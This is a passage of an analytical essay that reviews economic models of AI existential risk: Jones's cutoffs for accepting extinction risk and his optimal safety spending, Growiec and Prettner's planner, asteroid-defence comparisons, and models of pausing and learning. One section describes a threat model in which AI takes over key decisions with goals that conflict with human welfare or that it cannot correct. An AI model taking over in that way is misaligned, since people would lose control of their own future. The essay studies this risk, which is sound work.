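The models also assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If a singularity instead gave infinite consumption to a tenth of the population while everyone else continued at 2% growth, welfare with AI at γ = 2 would be 327.5 instead of 350, and the cutoff would fall from 7.1% to 0.8%. Most people would bear the extinction risk without any gain in consumption. Jones expects that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous amount of income to redistribute, but he is unsure about the transition. His cutoffs apply only if the redistribution happens.

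### How good is the evidence on γ?

The choice of γ matters more than the growth rate. Growiec and Prettner find the same in their own model, where a planner with γ above 1 tolerates little extinction risk however fast AI makes the economy grow. The value of γ is also hard to settle with data. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at today's income, whatever γ is. All his utility functions therefore imply the same choices for Americans now. They differ at 10 or 50 times today's consumption, a level at which nobody has yet made choices about risk.

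harsimony gives about 1.5 as the measured value. The cutoff would then be 10.3% for 10% growth and 16.7% for a singularity, more than double the figures for γ = 2. Jones defends values above 1 partly by pointing to the large literature that uses them, and partly by the absurdity of accepting near-certain extinction for infinite wealth. The second argument is fair, but it only rules out γ of 1 or less. It doesn't tell us whether to use 1.5 or 3.

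The ceiling may also not be fixed. Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell, who points out that a person with unlimited money can live better today than they could have a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy. New medicines, foods and devices may keep raising the ceiling. If a singularity raised it from 7 to 8 at γ = 2, and nothing else would have done so, the cutoff would rise from 7.1% to 19%.

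We cannot infer from people's current choices how much they would value goods that do not exist yet. This seems a more serious problem for Jones's cautious results than the exact value of γ. But even a higher ceiling on utility leaves the cutoff far below the 93% that near-log utility gives, and the mortality calculation already counts many of the new goods that would matter most, because they are medical.

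### The gains and the danger may come together

Jones thinks rapid growth and the danger of extinction go together, and the cutoff assumes that the growth happens if people survive. So the number to compare with the cutoff is the risk of extinction if human-level AI arrives, which Toby Ord puts at 20%. His overall figure for AI is 10% because he gave human-level AI only a 50% chance of arriving, but if it never arrives, there is no extra growth either.

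At γ = 1.5 this changes the decision. The cutoff for 10% growth is 10.3%, so a planner who compared it with Ord's 10% would narrowly go ahead. As a check, calculating welfare in full gives 333 without AI and 371 with AI and survival.

- Treating the growth as certain and the risk as 10% gives 0.9 × 371 = 334, slightly better than 333.
- Allowing for a 50% chance that AI brings neither growth nor danger gives 0.5 × 333 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 371 = 315, clearly worse.

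The chance that AI will disappoint lowers the expected gains as much as it lowers the extinction risk, so an optimist who expects AI to transform the economy can't cite that chance to play down the risk.

The danger from AI may arrive before the faster growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that production depends on "weak links", steps that hold everything else back until somebody automates them. The large gains will take longer because they require automating the vast majority of these links, but damage can be quick because breaking one may be enough. A malicious user might need only an AI that excels at software to attack the financial system or a virology lab.

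If the risk came immediately but the faster growth began only after 20 years, the cutoff at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to about 2.3%. Jones chose the 10% growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In a standard model where growth comes from research, reaching that rate would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

### Ordinary growth and a pause

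In the switch-off model, the economy stops growing when the AI stops. Houlden adds 2% growth whenever the AI is off, and also spreads the gains and the danger over the years in which they happen. AI now adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and the future at stake is worth more because the economy would grow even without AI.

With near-log utility, AI growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. At γ = 2 and γ = 3 the planner no longer uses the AI at all, so the 4.5-year run in Jones's model disappears. This is because the planner now compares the extra growth from AI, divided by the yearly risk, with the value of the whole future. At γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2%, the growth side is (10% − 2%)/1%, or 8, while the future is worth 13 on the scale where Jones's year of life is worth 6. The result is the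 same at any discount rate below 7%.

Ordinary growth of 2% a year matters less when AI makes the economy grow faster. It would matter much less if AI growth were 30% a year, and in that case Houlden finds answers only modestly different from Jones's.

Houlden also asks whether a pause would be worthwhile if it made the AI safer. In one exercise, a six-month pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and AI growth is 30%. Waiting delays the gains, and discounting makes later gains worth less. The pause helped only when risk aversion was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. It raised the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowered it by around 0.4% in other cases.

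In another exercise, the planner chooses how long to pause, and each year of waiting lowers the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. At the 10% rate, a five-year pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. The original post concluded that more risk-averse planners should not pause at all.

That conclusion was wrong, as Houlden explained in a correction added to the top of the post in August 2025. The code had found choices that were better than similar ones instead of the best ones overall. With the code corrected, some pause was worthwhile in more cases. Houlden left the original table and text in place, so a reader who skips the correction will get the wrong result.

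With γ = 2, a 2% discount rate, AI growth of 30% and a risk that falls by 10% for each year of waiting, using the AI immediately raises expected welfare by 1.2% compared with never using it. Waiting ten years first raises it by 2.1%. A risk-averse planner gains from waiting because extra consumption during those years would add little to welfare, while a lower risk protects all future welfare. The calculation assumes that risk falls simply because time passes. Houlden doubts this and says a pause would make the AI safer only if it came with investment in safety research.

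## How much should be spent to make AI less dangerous?

Houlden thinks a pause would need safety research, which costs money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of national income people should spend to lower the risk that it kills them. Unless he says otherwise, he counts only people already alive.

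### The comparison with Covid-19

During the pandemic, Americans stayed at home and spent less, and the lost activity came to nearly 4% of GDP. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, a mortality rate that Jones puts at about 0.3%. The median AI researcher in a large survey put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones argues that if 4% of GDP was a sensible response to a 0.3% risk, a similar amount may be sensible for AI.

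Jones is reluctant to rely on the comparison with Covid, since there is little sense that 4% was the right amount to spend. The 0.3% also measures the deaths that happened despite the precautions, not the deaths that the 4% prevented. The New York Fed economist Danial Lashkari notes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that the deaths and costs were clear for Covid but are more speculative for AI. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, stresses that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, whereas money spent on AI safety also protects everyone who paid nothing.

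The value of a statistical life gives a firmer starting point. At $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. This is a one-time sum, so if the danger lies within the next 20 years, spreading it over that period comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

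### Effectiveness, risk and the value of life

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and mitigation for T years, and at the end of that time AI either kills everyone or does not. They should move money into mitigation until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. He rearranges this condition into a product of three numbers:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

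Here s is the share of income spent on mitigation, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η (eta), is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a first estimate, Jones uses numbers he considers low. He sets η at 0.01, δ at 1%, and V at 180 ($10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000). The product of the three is 1.8%.

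In the full model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before:

risk after spending = δ₀ × (1 − φ) + δ₀ × φ × e^(−ks)

- The risk without any mitigation, δ₀, is 1%.
- The share of that risk that money could ever remove, φ (phi), is one half.
- The speed at which spending removes it is k. Jones assumes that a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. For ten years of spending, k is then 10 × log 2, or 6.93.
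- V falls from 180 to about 122, because a 40-year-old will have 30 years left to lose in ten years' time instead of 40, and because Jones discounts by 1% a year.

The best share s then satisfies

e^(ks) = k × φ × δ₀ × V × (1 − s)^γ

With γ at 2, the first four factors on the right multiply to 4.23. At s = 15.8%, the left side is 2.99 and the right side is 4.23 × 0.842², or 3.00. So the baseline answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

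| Assumption | Best share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without mitigation is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without mitigation is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of a statistical life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
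| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Optimal spending falls when mitigation works badly, because the money achieves little, but it also falls when mitigation works very well, because people need less of it. Risk aversion (γ) matters much less here than in the decision whether to build AI at all, because Jones takes the value of life from the VSL instead of deriving it from γ. The same equation gives 19% at γ = 0.5 and 13% at γ = 4.

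### When the best amount is zero

The equation also shows when people should spend nothing. At s = 0, the left side is 1 and the last factor on the right is 1. The first dollar is therefore worth spending only if

k × φ × δ₀ × V > 1

Jones simplifies k to 5, half of the removable risk times ten years, and φ × δ₀ × V to 0.6, so their product is 3. Some spending would therefore be worthwhile as long as the baseline risk was more than a third of its assumed value, or about 0.33%. With the exact k, the product is 4.23 and the break-even risk is 0.24%.

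The break-even risk depends on how well mitigation works. It would be 0.59% if money could remove only 20% of the risk, 0.73% if spending a year's GDP eliminated only 20% of the removable risk, and 1.8% if both were true.

To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with random values. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, the fraction of that share that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending nothing was best in 33% of the runs, and spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65%. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and spending nothing was best in 13% of the runs.

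### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

These results conflict with the value of life used to calculate them. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that in the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. People who care only about themselves should reject that trade, yet in the baseline they spend more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade.

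The cause seems to be that the model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but counts only one year of lost consumption as the cost. Counting the cost in all ten years divides the product of 4.23 by ten. The first dollar then returns 42 cents, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and the break-even risk rises from 0.24% to 2.4%. The table below shows the solutions for both versions.

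| Risk without mitigation | Best share of GDP, cost counted for one year | Best share of GDP, cost counted for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 1%, one future generation also counts | 29.5% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the same change, the best amount to spend would be zero in roughly 85% of Jones's simulation runs. The first dollar spent would return about 50 cents on average, or $2.60 if the risk ranged up to 10%.

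Jones still states in the abstract of his later published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even with no weight on future generations. When the cost is counted in full, that holds for people who accept the surveyed researchers' 5% estimate of the risk or who give some weight to those not yet born, but not for a selfish society that puts the risk at 1% and shares Jones's guess about how effective the spending would be.

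That guess deserves at least as much attention as the risk. Even at a 1% risk, the first dollar pays for itself if spending a year's GDP, almost $30 trillion, would eliminate more than about 80% of the removable danger. Jones's smooth curve also makes no special allowance for cheap early measures. On that curve, the first $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.005 percentage points, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion package to lower a broader risk by at least 0.1 points.

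### What a planner would accept and pay

Growiec and Prettner approach the question from the value of the whole future. They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps, each with its own probability:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives;
- p₂, that it takes over the decisions that matter;
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start;
- p₄, that its goals begin well but it cannot correct them when circumstances change.

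The chance of doom is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, or about 19% if each probability is one half. In the model, explosive growth requires the takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The takeover therefore brings both the wealth and the danger. An AI could cause disaster by ignoring people altogether, or by pursuing a target that leaves out something they need, such as breathable air. It could also let the side effects of rapid growth pile up, or stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it.

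Growiec and Prettner add up utility over all future years, discounted and weighted by the chance that humanity has survived. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and by 5% to 40% with one. The table shows the highest immediate risk of extinction that their planner would accept for growth of 30% a year.

| γ | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% |
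|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

One passage in the paper gives the middle figure for γ = 1.5 as 0.0028%, which is a slip for 0.28%.

If extinction were certain but came later, a planner with a 3% discount rate would accept the bargain as long as humanity had at least 42 more years at γ = 1, or 196 years at γ = 1.5. If the yearly danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with γ of 1.5 or more would essentially never accept it.

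The drop from 45% to 0.28% between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5 is far steeper than in Jones's work on whether to build AI, and much of it comes from where the utility scale begins. Growiec and Prettner use

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

which equals zero at C = 1, a subsistence level below which people die. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, as though subsistence were roughly one dollar a year. At γ = 1.5 utility has a ceiling of 2 and is already 99.5% of the way there, so even infinite wealth could justify at most a 0.5% risk.

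On the same scale, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 at γ = 2, while Jones's figure is six. Using Jones's figure in their formula, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, greatly changes the tolerated risk.

| γ | Subsistence at 1/47,000 of today's consumption | A year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
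| 2 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

The near-zero tolerance that Growiec and Prettner report for γ above 1 depends on a value of life that nobody's behaviour supports. At γ = 1.5 and six years of consumption, the planner would also accept certain extinction sooner, after 63 years instead of 196.

Lashkari offers evidence that γ may be below 1. In studies that compare people with different incomes, a 10% higher income raises the VSL by 5% to 10%. In Jones's formula, this fits a γ between 0.3 and 0.8, the range in which a planner would take almost any gamble. But the studies compare ordinary incomes, so they provide little evidence of how people would value a fifty-fold rise in income.

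Growiec and Prettner's willingness-to-pay results hold up better because they report them only for γ = 1, where the starting point of the scale matters less. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the figure is 80%. For a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, the figure is 25%, and it stays above 10% for every growth rate and discount rate they try.

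The planner could bear a sacrifice of 87.5% because an economy that grows by 30% a year becomes eight times as large in seven years. In effect, the planner agrees to reach each level of wealth seven years late. The percentages are therefore no guide to a budget for today, when giving up 87.5% of consumption would cause destitution. They are the most the planner would pay for complete safety, and the calculation leaves out whether money can buy it.

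### What asteroid defence implies about the value of a life

Chevalier calls Jones's core conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, seemingly incontrovertible. She asks whether governments act as if they accept his prices. Asteroid defence is a good test because an impact could also kill everyone, and because deflecting an asteroid protects people in countries that contributed nothing.

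In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but gave it little money at first. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier works out in four steps what the spending implies.

- An impact that might end civilisation has a yearly chance of about 1 in 700,000. A city-destroying impact has a chance of 1 in 20,000, and a 2% chance of hitting the United States. Together they give Americans a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million.
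- She guesses that the programme has halved this risk, which removes 12 in a million over ten years.
- Among 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives on average.
- The programme cost about $3 billion, so each life cost roughly $0.75 million.

Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

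The $0.75 million figure is rough and could be too low or too high. The calculation counts a city-destroying impact as killing every American. Leaving those impacts out lowers the lives saved to about 2,400 and raises the figure to $1.2 million. But the calculation also leaves out benefits after the first ten years and all lives outside the United States. Counting all 8 billion people lowers the cost to about $50,000 per life.

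A low average cost per life saved is also weak evidence that a government places a low value on lives. A sensible government spends until the next dollar is no longer worth it, so the average life saved can cost much less than the most it would pay. A government that valued lives at $7.5 million could still have paid an average of $0.75 million if the first surveys and tests were cheap and further ones would achieve much less. Chevalier assumes constant returns, with each dollar saving as many lives as the last. She acknowledges that diminishing returns would raise the implied value of a life, but still thinks that spending is probably low.

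She considers several explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the deaths. Or they may care a great deal but misjudge small probabilities, so that politicians feel little pressure to act. She thinks this is especially likely for AI, where the probability is subjective and the public cannot easily tell whether spending is adequate. The public does not seem indifferent, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey opposed asteroid defence by NASA. Countries may also rely on others to pay, and some might even take more risk with AI because others are working to reduce it.

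Only the explanation that people care less about extinction would count against Jones's prices. If the cause is misjudged odds or countries not paying their share, governments are spending too little by their own citizens' standards. Jones's prices also come from behaviour, but a worker's choice to take a risky job is better evidence of what people value than a space budget is, because the worker bears the danger and receives the pay, whereas the budget passes through Congress and mostly benefits other countries. Chevalier's calculation therefore describes how governments behave, which is good reason to doubt that they will spend what Jones recommends, but it does not refute the recommendation.

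### What the field spends and what it could use

Estimates of current spending on AI safety are old or rough. Growiec and Prettner cite figures of about $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020, about 400 people working on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) in 2022, and a 1% to 3% share of AI publications on safety. All three have probably risen. More recently, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) claimed a shortfall of more than a thousandfold in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post written with help from AI. Against the post's lower target of $290 billion a year, that would put spending below about $290 million, but the claim deserves little weight.

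Jones's argument doesn't depend on an exact total. He told Gilson (2026), for a Stanford article, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Even if spending had grown a hundredfold since 2020, it would now be $5 billion, or 0.016% of GDP.

The total also depends on what counts as safety. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the danger also change how companies develop AI, so safety spending is hard to separate from the pace of development. He compares Jones's 1% of GDP with the 0.6% to 1.2% that the United States spends on climate change and the roughly 1% it was investing in AI itself in 2025.

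At $1 million a year for each researcher, including computers, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 people, compared with the 400 who worked in the field in 2022. No field could train that many people or find useful problems for them within a few years. The field could spend money faster on computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that developers build safety knowledge with the same computing power that advances their most capable systems, and treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines who should pay for that computing power, and when, but describes its numbers as a scenario built from judgments about risk. Neither paper therefore gives a measured return on the spending.

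In his slides, Jones suggests a smaller amount, a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, which he calls straightforward to justify. He leaves open how to spend it, but his suggestions include slowing AI development while investing in safety research, concentrating on narrower AI such as medical tools, and taxing AI chips to pay for the research.

A simple test can replace the curve. At a VSL of $10 million, and counting only Americans, an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million. If the total risk is 1%, the money has to cut that risk by one part in 34,000. An extra $100 billion has to cut it by one part in 340. Funders could plausibly achieve the first cut by paying for good research that now lacks money. The second would take kinds of work that hardly exist yet, or a slowdown, whose cost in lost growth would count as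 part of the spending.

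## Does slowing AI down lower the total risk?

Slowing AI development reduces growth, and whether it also reduces risk depends on where the danger comes from. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk builds up with the time society spends at a level of technology. In a world with nuclear weapons, for instance, there is some chance of nuclear war every year, even if nobody invents anything new. Step risk comes with each advance to a new level, as when a company trains a more capable AI system whose behaviour nobody can yet predict. Slower development adds years of state risk, and society still has to take the same steps.

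### Why the mix matters

Suppose society has to pass through ten stages of technology to reach a safe one, and each stage takes a year at the present pace. Suppose also that state risk is 1% a year and step risk is 1% a stage, both made-up numbers. The cumulative hazard is then 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives an 18% risk of catastrophe. The table shows the risk at other speeds.

| Pace | Years to safety | Risk if a step is equally dangerous at any pace | Risk if a step taken twice as fast is twice as dangerous |
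|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 | 26% | 22% |
| Present | 10 | 18% | 18% |
| Double | 5 | 14% | 22% |

If steps are equally dangerous at any pace, going faster is always safer. But steps might be more dangerous at a faster pace, because people have less time to learn from one before they take the next. In that case there is a safest speed, which in this example happens to be the present one. With state risk at 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the safest speed would be about a third of the present one, and the total risk would be 6% instead of 10%.

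Stopping for good at today's level of technology removes all the step risk, but it is safe only if that level is safe. A state risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century and approaches certainty after that.

### The time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with state risk alone. Their hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and society passes through each level once, so they can add up the danger by level instead of by year:

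cumulative hazard = sum over all levels of (hazard rate at that level × years spent there)

Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology, which lowers the total risk if that total is finite. The total can be finite only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, and falls fast enough. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain sooner or later at any speed. If a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, the yearly danger might be much lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the last century again.

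Carl Sagan and others have called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity can destroy itself but hasn't yet made itself safe. The phrase assumes that safety comes later, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might. They let society buy safety, with a hazard rate δ of

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky kinds of production or by paying for pandemic detection. The number α measures how fast technology raises the danger, β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it, and δ̄ sets the scale. With the values α = 1 and β = 2 that the two economists use in their simulation, a doubling of technology could have these effects:

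- If people consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles.
- If they consume 41% more than before, x is 0.71 and the hazard rate stays the same, since 2 × 0.71² is 1.
- If they consume only as much as before, x is 0.5 and the hazard rate halves.

A social planner who discounts the future chooses x each year. At first people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner devotes a growing share of output to safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries get richer.

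The outcome depends on risk aversion, γ. The table uses their formulas to show what happens in the long run if technology grows by 2% a year.

| γ | Hazard rate, yearly change | Consumption, yearly growth | Share of output consumed, yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.4% | 0.8% | −1.2% |
| 2 | −0.7% | 0.7% | −1.3% |
| 3 | −1.0% | 0.5% | −1.5% |

When γ is above 1, adding 1% to everyone's consumption is worth less and less as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The planner therefore keeps trading consumption for safety, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. When γ is 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, so the hazard added up over time grows without limit. When γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level. In both cases catastrophe is eventually certain. The same high γ that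 made Jones's planner refuse gambles on AI therefore makes growth safer here, because cautious people buy more safety as they get richer.

The two economists' simulation uses a γ of 1.5 and starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, and it peaks around 2050. In the simulation, the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise it to 65.7%.

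That is a small gain for a decade of progress. The cumulative hazard from now on is about 0.43, of which only about 0.03 comes before the peak. The rest comes during the long decline afterwards, when the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year. A permanent slowdown does more damage. With these values, humanity can survive only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. Exponential growth meets that condition, but if technology grows by the same fixed amount every year, catastrophe is certain.

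### If society does not buy safety

The simulated planner makes very large sacrifices. If it cut the share of output consumed by 1.2% a year for a century, people would end up consuming about 30% of what they otherwise could. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this misses most of what their model counts as safety, such as consumption forgone because of regulation, but the gap between actual safety efforts and the planner's is still very large.

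If society spent nothing, the hazard rate would rise in step with technology. Starting from 0.1% a year, the risk would grow as follows.

| Yearly growth of technology | Risk within 100 years | Risk within 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 2% | 27% | 93% |
| 4% | 74% | almost 100% |

Catastrophe is eventually certain in every row, so speed makes no difference to the chance that it ever happens, which is the measure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. Speed does affect when it happens, and that matters greatly to people who expect to live through the next century or whose children will. The claim that acceleration cannot increase the risk of an inevitable catastrophe is correct but leaves out this difference in timing.

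Society might fail to buy safety because the people who would have to pay are not the ones in danger, or because companies and countries are racing one another. AI adds another problem. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, and they argue that people would have to get the AI's goals right beforehand, without trial and error. If they are right, wealth that arrives after the takeover comes too late to pay for safety, and risk never reaches the falling half of the curve.

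The evidence that a Kuznets curve will appear is thin. Aschenbrenner's original draft of the argument warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research has steeply diminishing returns. According to a forum post titled *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the early model tied the danger to consumption, whereas technology plausibly drives the worst risks. The later model ties the danger to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that it withstands his criticism. But it still describes what a planner would do, which is weak evidence about what governments will do.

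Post-growth economists, who reject rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that developing advanced AI in an economy that aims at endless growth is likely to raise existential risk, because people would in effect be training the AI to pursue growth in ways that harm them.

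### Slowing AI is different from slowing everything

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about faster growth applies when every technology that affects the danger arrives sooner, including the protective ones. They point out that it may be possible to speed up vaccines while holding back tools for engineering pathogens, and that this may well lower the danger more than any change in overall speed.

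They also give an example in which acceleration raises the total risk. Technology multiplies the hazard rate, while safeguards improve on a fixed timetable and divide it by (1 + t)² after t years. Suppose the rate starts at 1% a year. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the risk that a catastrophe ever happens is 2%. If it grows like the 1.5th power, the risk is 17% within a century, and catastrophe is eventually certain. AI would fit this example if capabilities advanced faster but safety research, laws and inspections still took as long as they do now.

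Popular accounts of the paper tend to miss the distinction between slowing AI and slowing research as a whole. James Pethokoukis, in *AI acceleration*, a post about the 2024 version in the newsletter Faster, please!, warns that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". The paper doesn't show this, because a pause in AI alone would leave most other research going, including work on vaccines and the detection of new diseases.

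A pause adds state risk if advanced AI would reduce other dangers. Suppose AI would immediately remove the whole 0.1% yearly hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which is a very generous assumption. Ten years of delay would then add about one percentage point of risk. The pause would still improve the odds of survival if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that, for example from 10% to 8%.

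Adding step risk also changes the model. If an experiment is equally dangerous whenever people do it, doing it sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only giving it up for good lowers that risk. In the revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A passage of the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that if the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases step risk, which limits the safest growth rate. That rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, as in the last column of the first table.

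The business blog 2PM concludes from the paper that slowing down is almost never safer. The quoted condition doesn't support that, because the safest rate could be above zero and still be far below the present one.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In these models, people know how dangerous each level of technology is. In practice, a slowdown might be useful mainly because it gives people time to find out. The value of that time depends on how they learn.

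In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study gradual adoption when harm may be irreversible and society learns about it by waiting. Joshua Gans's *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) considers the case in which society learns about a technology's harms only by using it.

An example with made-up numbers shows why this matters. A new technology has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it would bring benefits worth 1 a year for 20 years. Otherwise it is dangerous, brings no benefits, and does irreversible harm worth 50 if fully used. Society can adopt it fully now, wait five years, or use it at a tenth of full scale for five years. If society waits or starts small, after five years it drops the technology if it has learned of the danger, and otherwise adopts it fully.

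| How people learn | Adopt fully now | Wait five years | Start at a tenth of full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the passage of time | 13 | 13.5 | 13.45 |
| Only by use | 13 | 8.5 | 13.45 |
| Only by use, and even small-scale use can do the full harm | 13 | 8.5 | 8.95 |

If people can learn about the danger just by letting time pass, waiting is best, because it gives up 4.5 in benefits and avoids an expected harm of 5. If they can learn only by using the technology, waiting only causes delay, and a small start is best because it limits the harm while they learn.

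A regulator may not know which kind of learning applies. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds and shows that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the pace of adoption that changes as evidence arrives. In the first two rows of the table, the small start has a similar advantage, since it is never far from the best choice, whereas waiting can be much worse.

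The third row is the difficult one for AI. If a single system in a single laboratory could cause a catastrophe, a small trial carries the whole risk and only a fraction of the benefit. Immediate full adoption then looks better than a trial, and the decision is again a single gamble like Jones's. Society would need a safer way to learn than using the technology, such as research on systems that are not yet dangerous.

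### Learning first, then catching up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines that possibility in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers a period that starts when AI has fully automated software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. At any moment the monthly hazard rate is

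hazard rate = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state risk of running the current system for a month, k is the step risk of each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger from all later systems.

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published proposals for slowing American frontier AI development in August 2026. In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A 25% chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative hazard of log 4, or 1.386. Gan assumes half of this is state risk. Three-quarters of it comes in the last three months, when AI is speeding up its own development and the systems are strongest.

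Those numbers don't determine how much protection research provides. Gan infers it from another of the group's judgments, that the probability would fall to about 40% under a regime in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats this regime as a one-year pause at the start.

- If a month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later danger, a year removes 64%. The later hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.493.
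- Waiting for a year adds 0.018, because the first systems are not very dangerous.
- The total is 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40%.

The 8.3% is therefore the number needed to turn one forecast into another, not a measurement.

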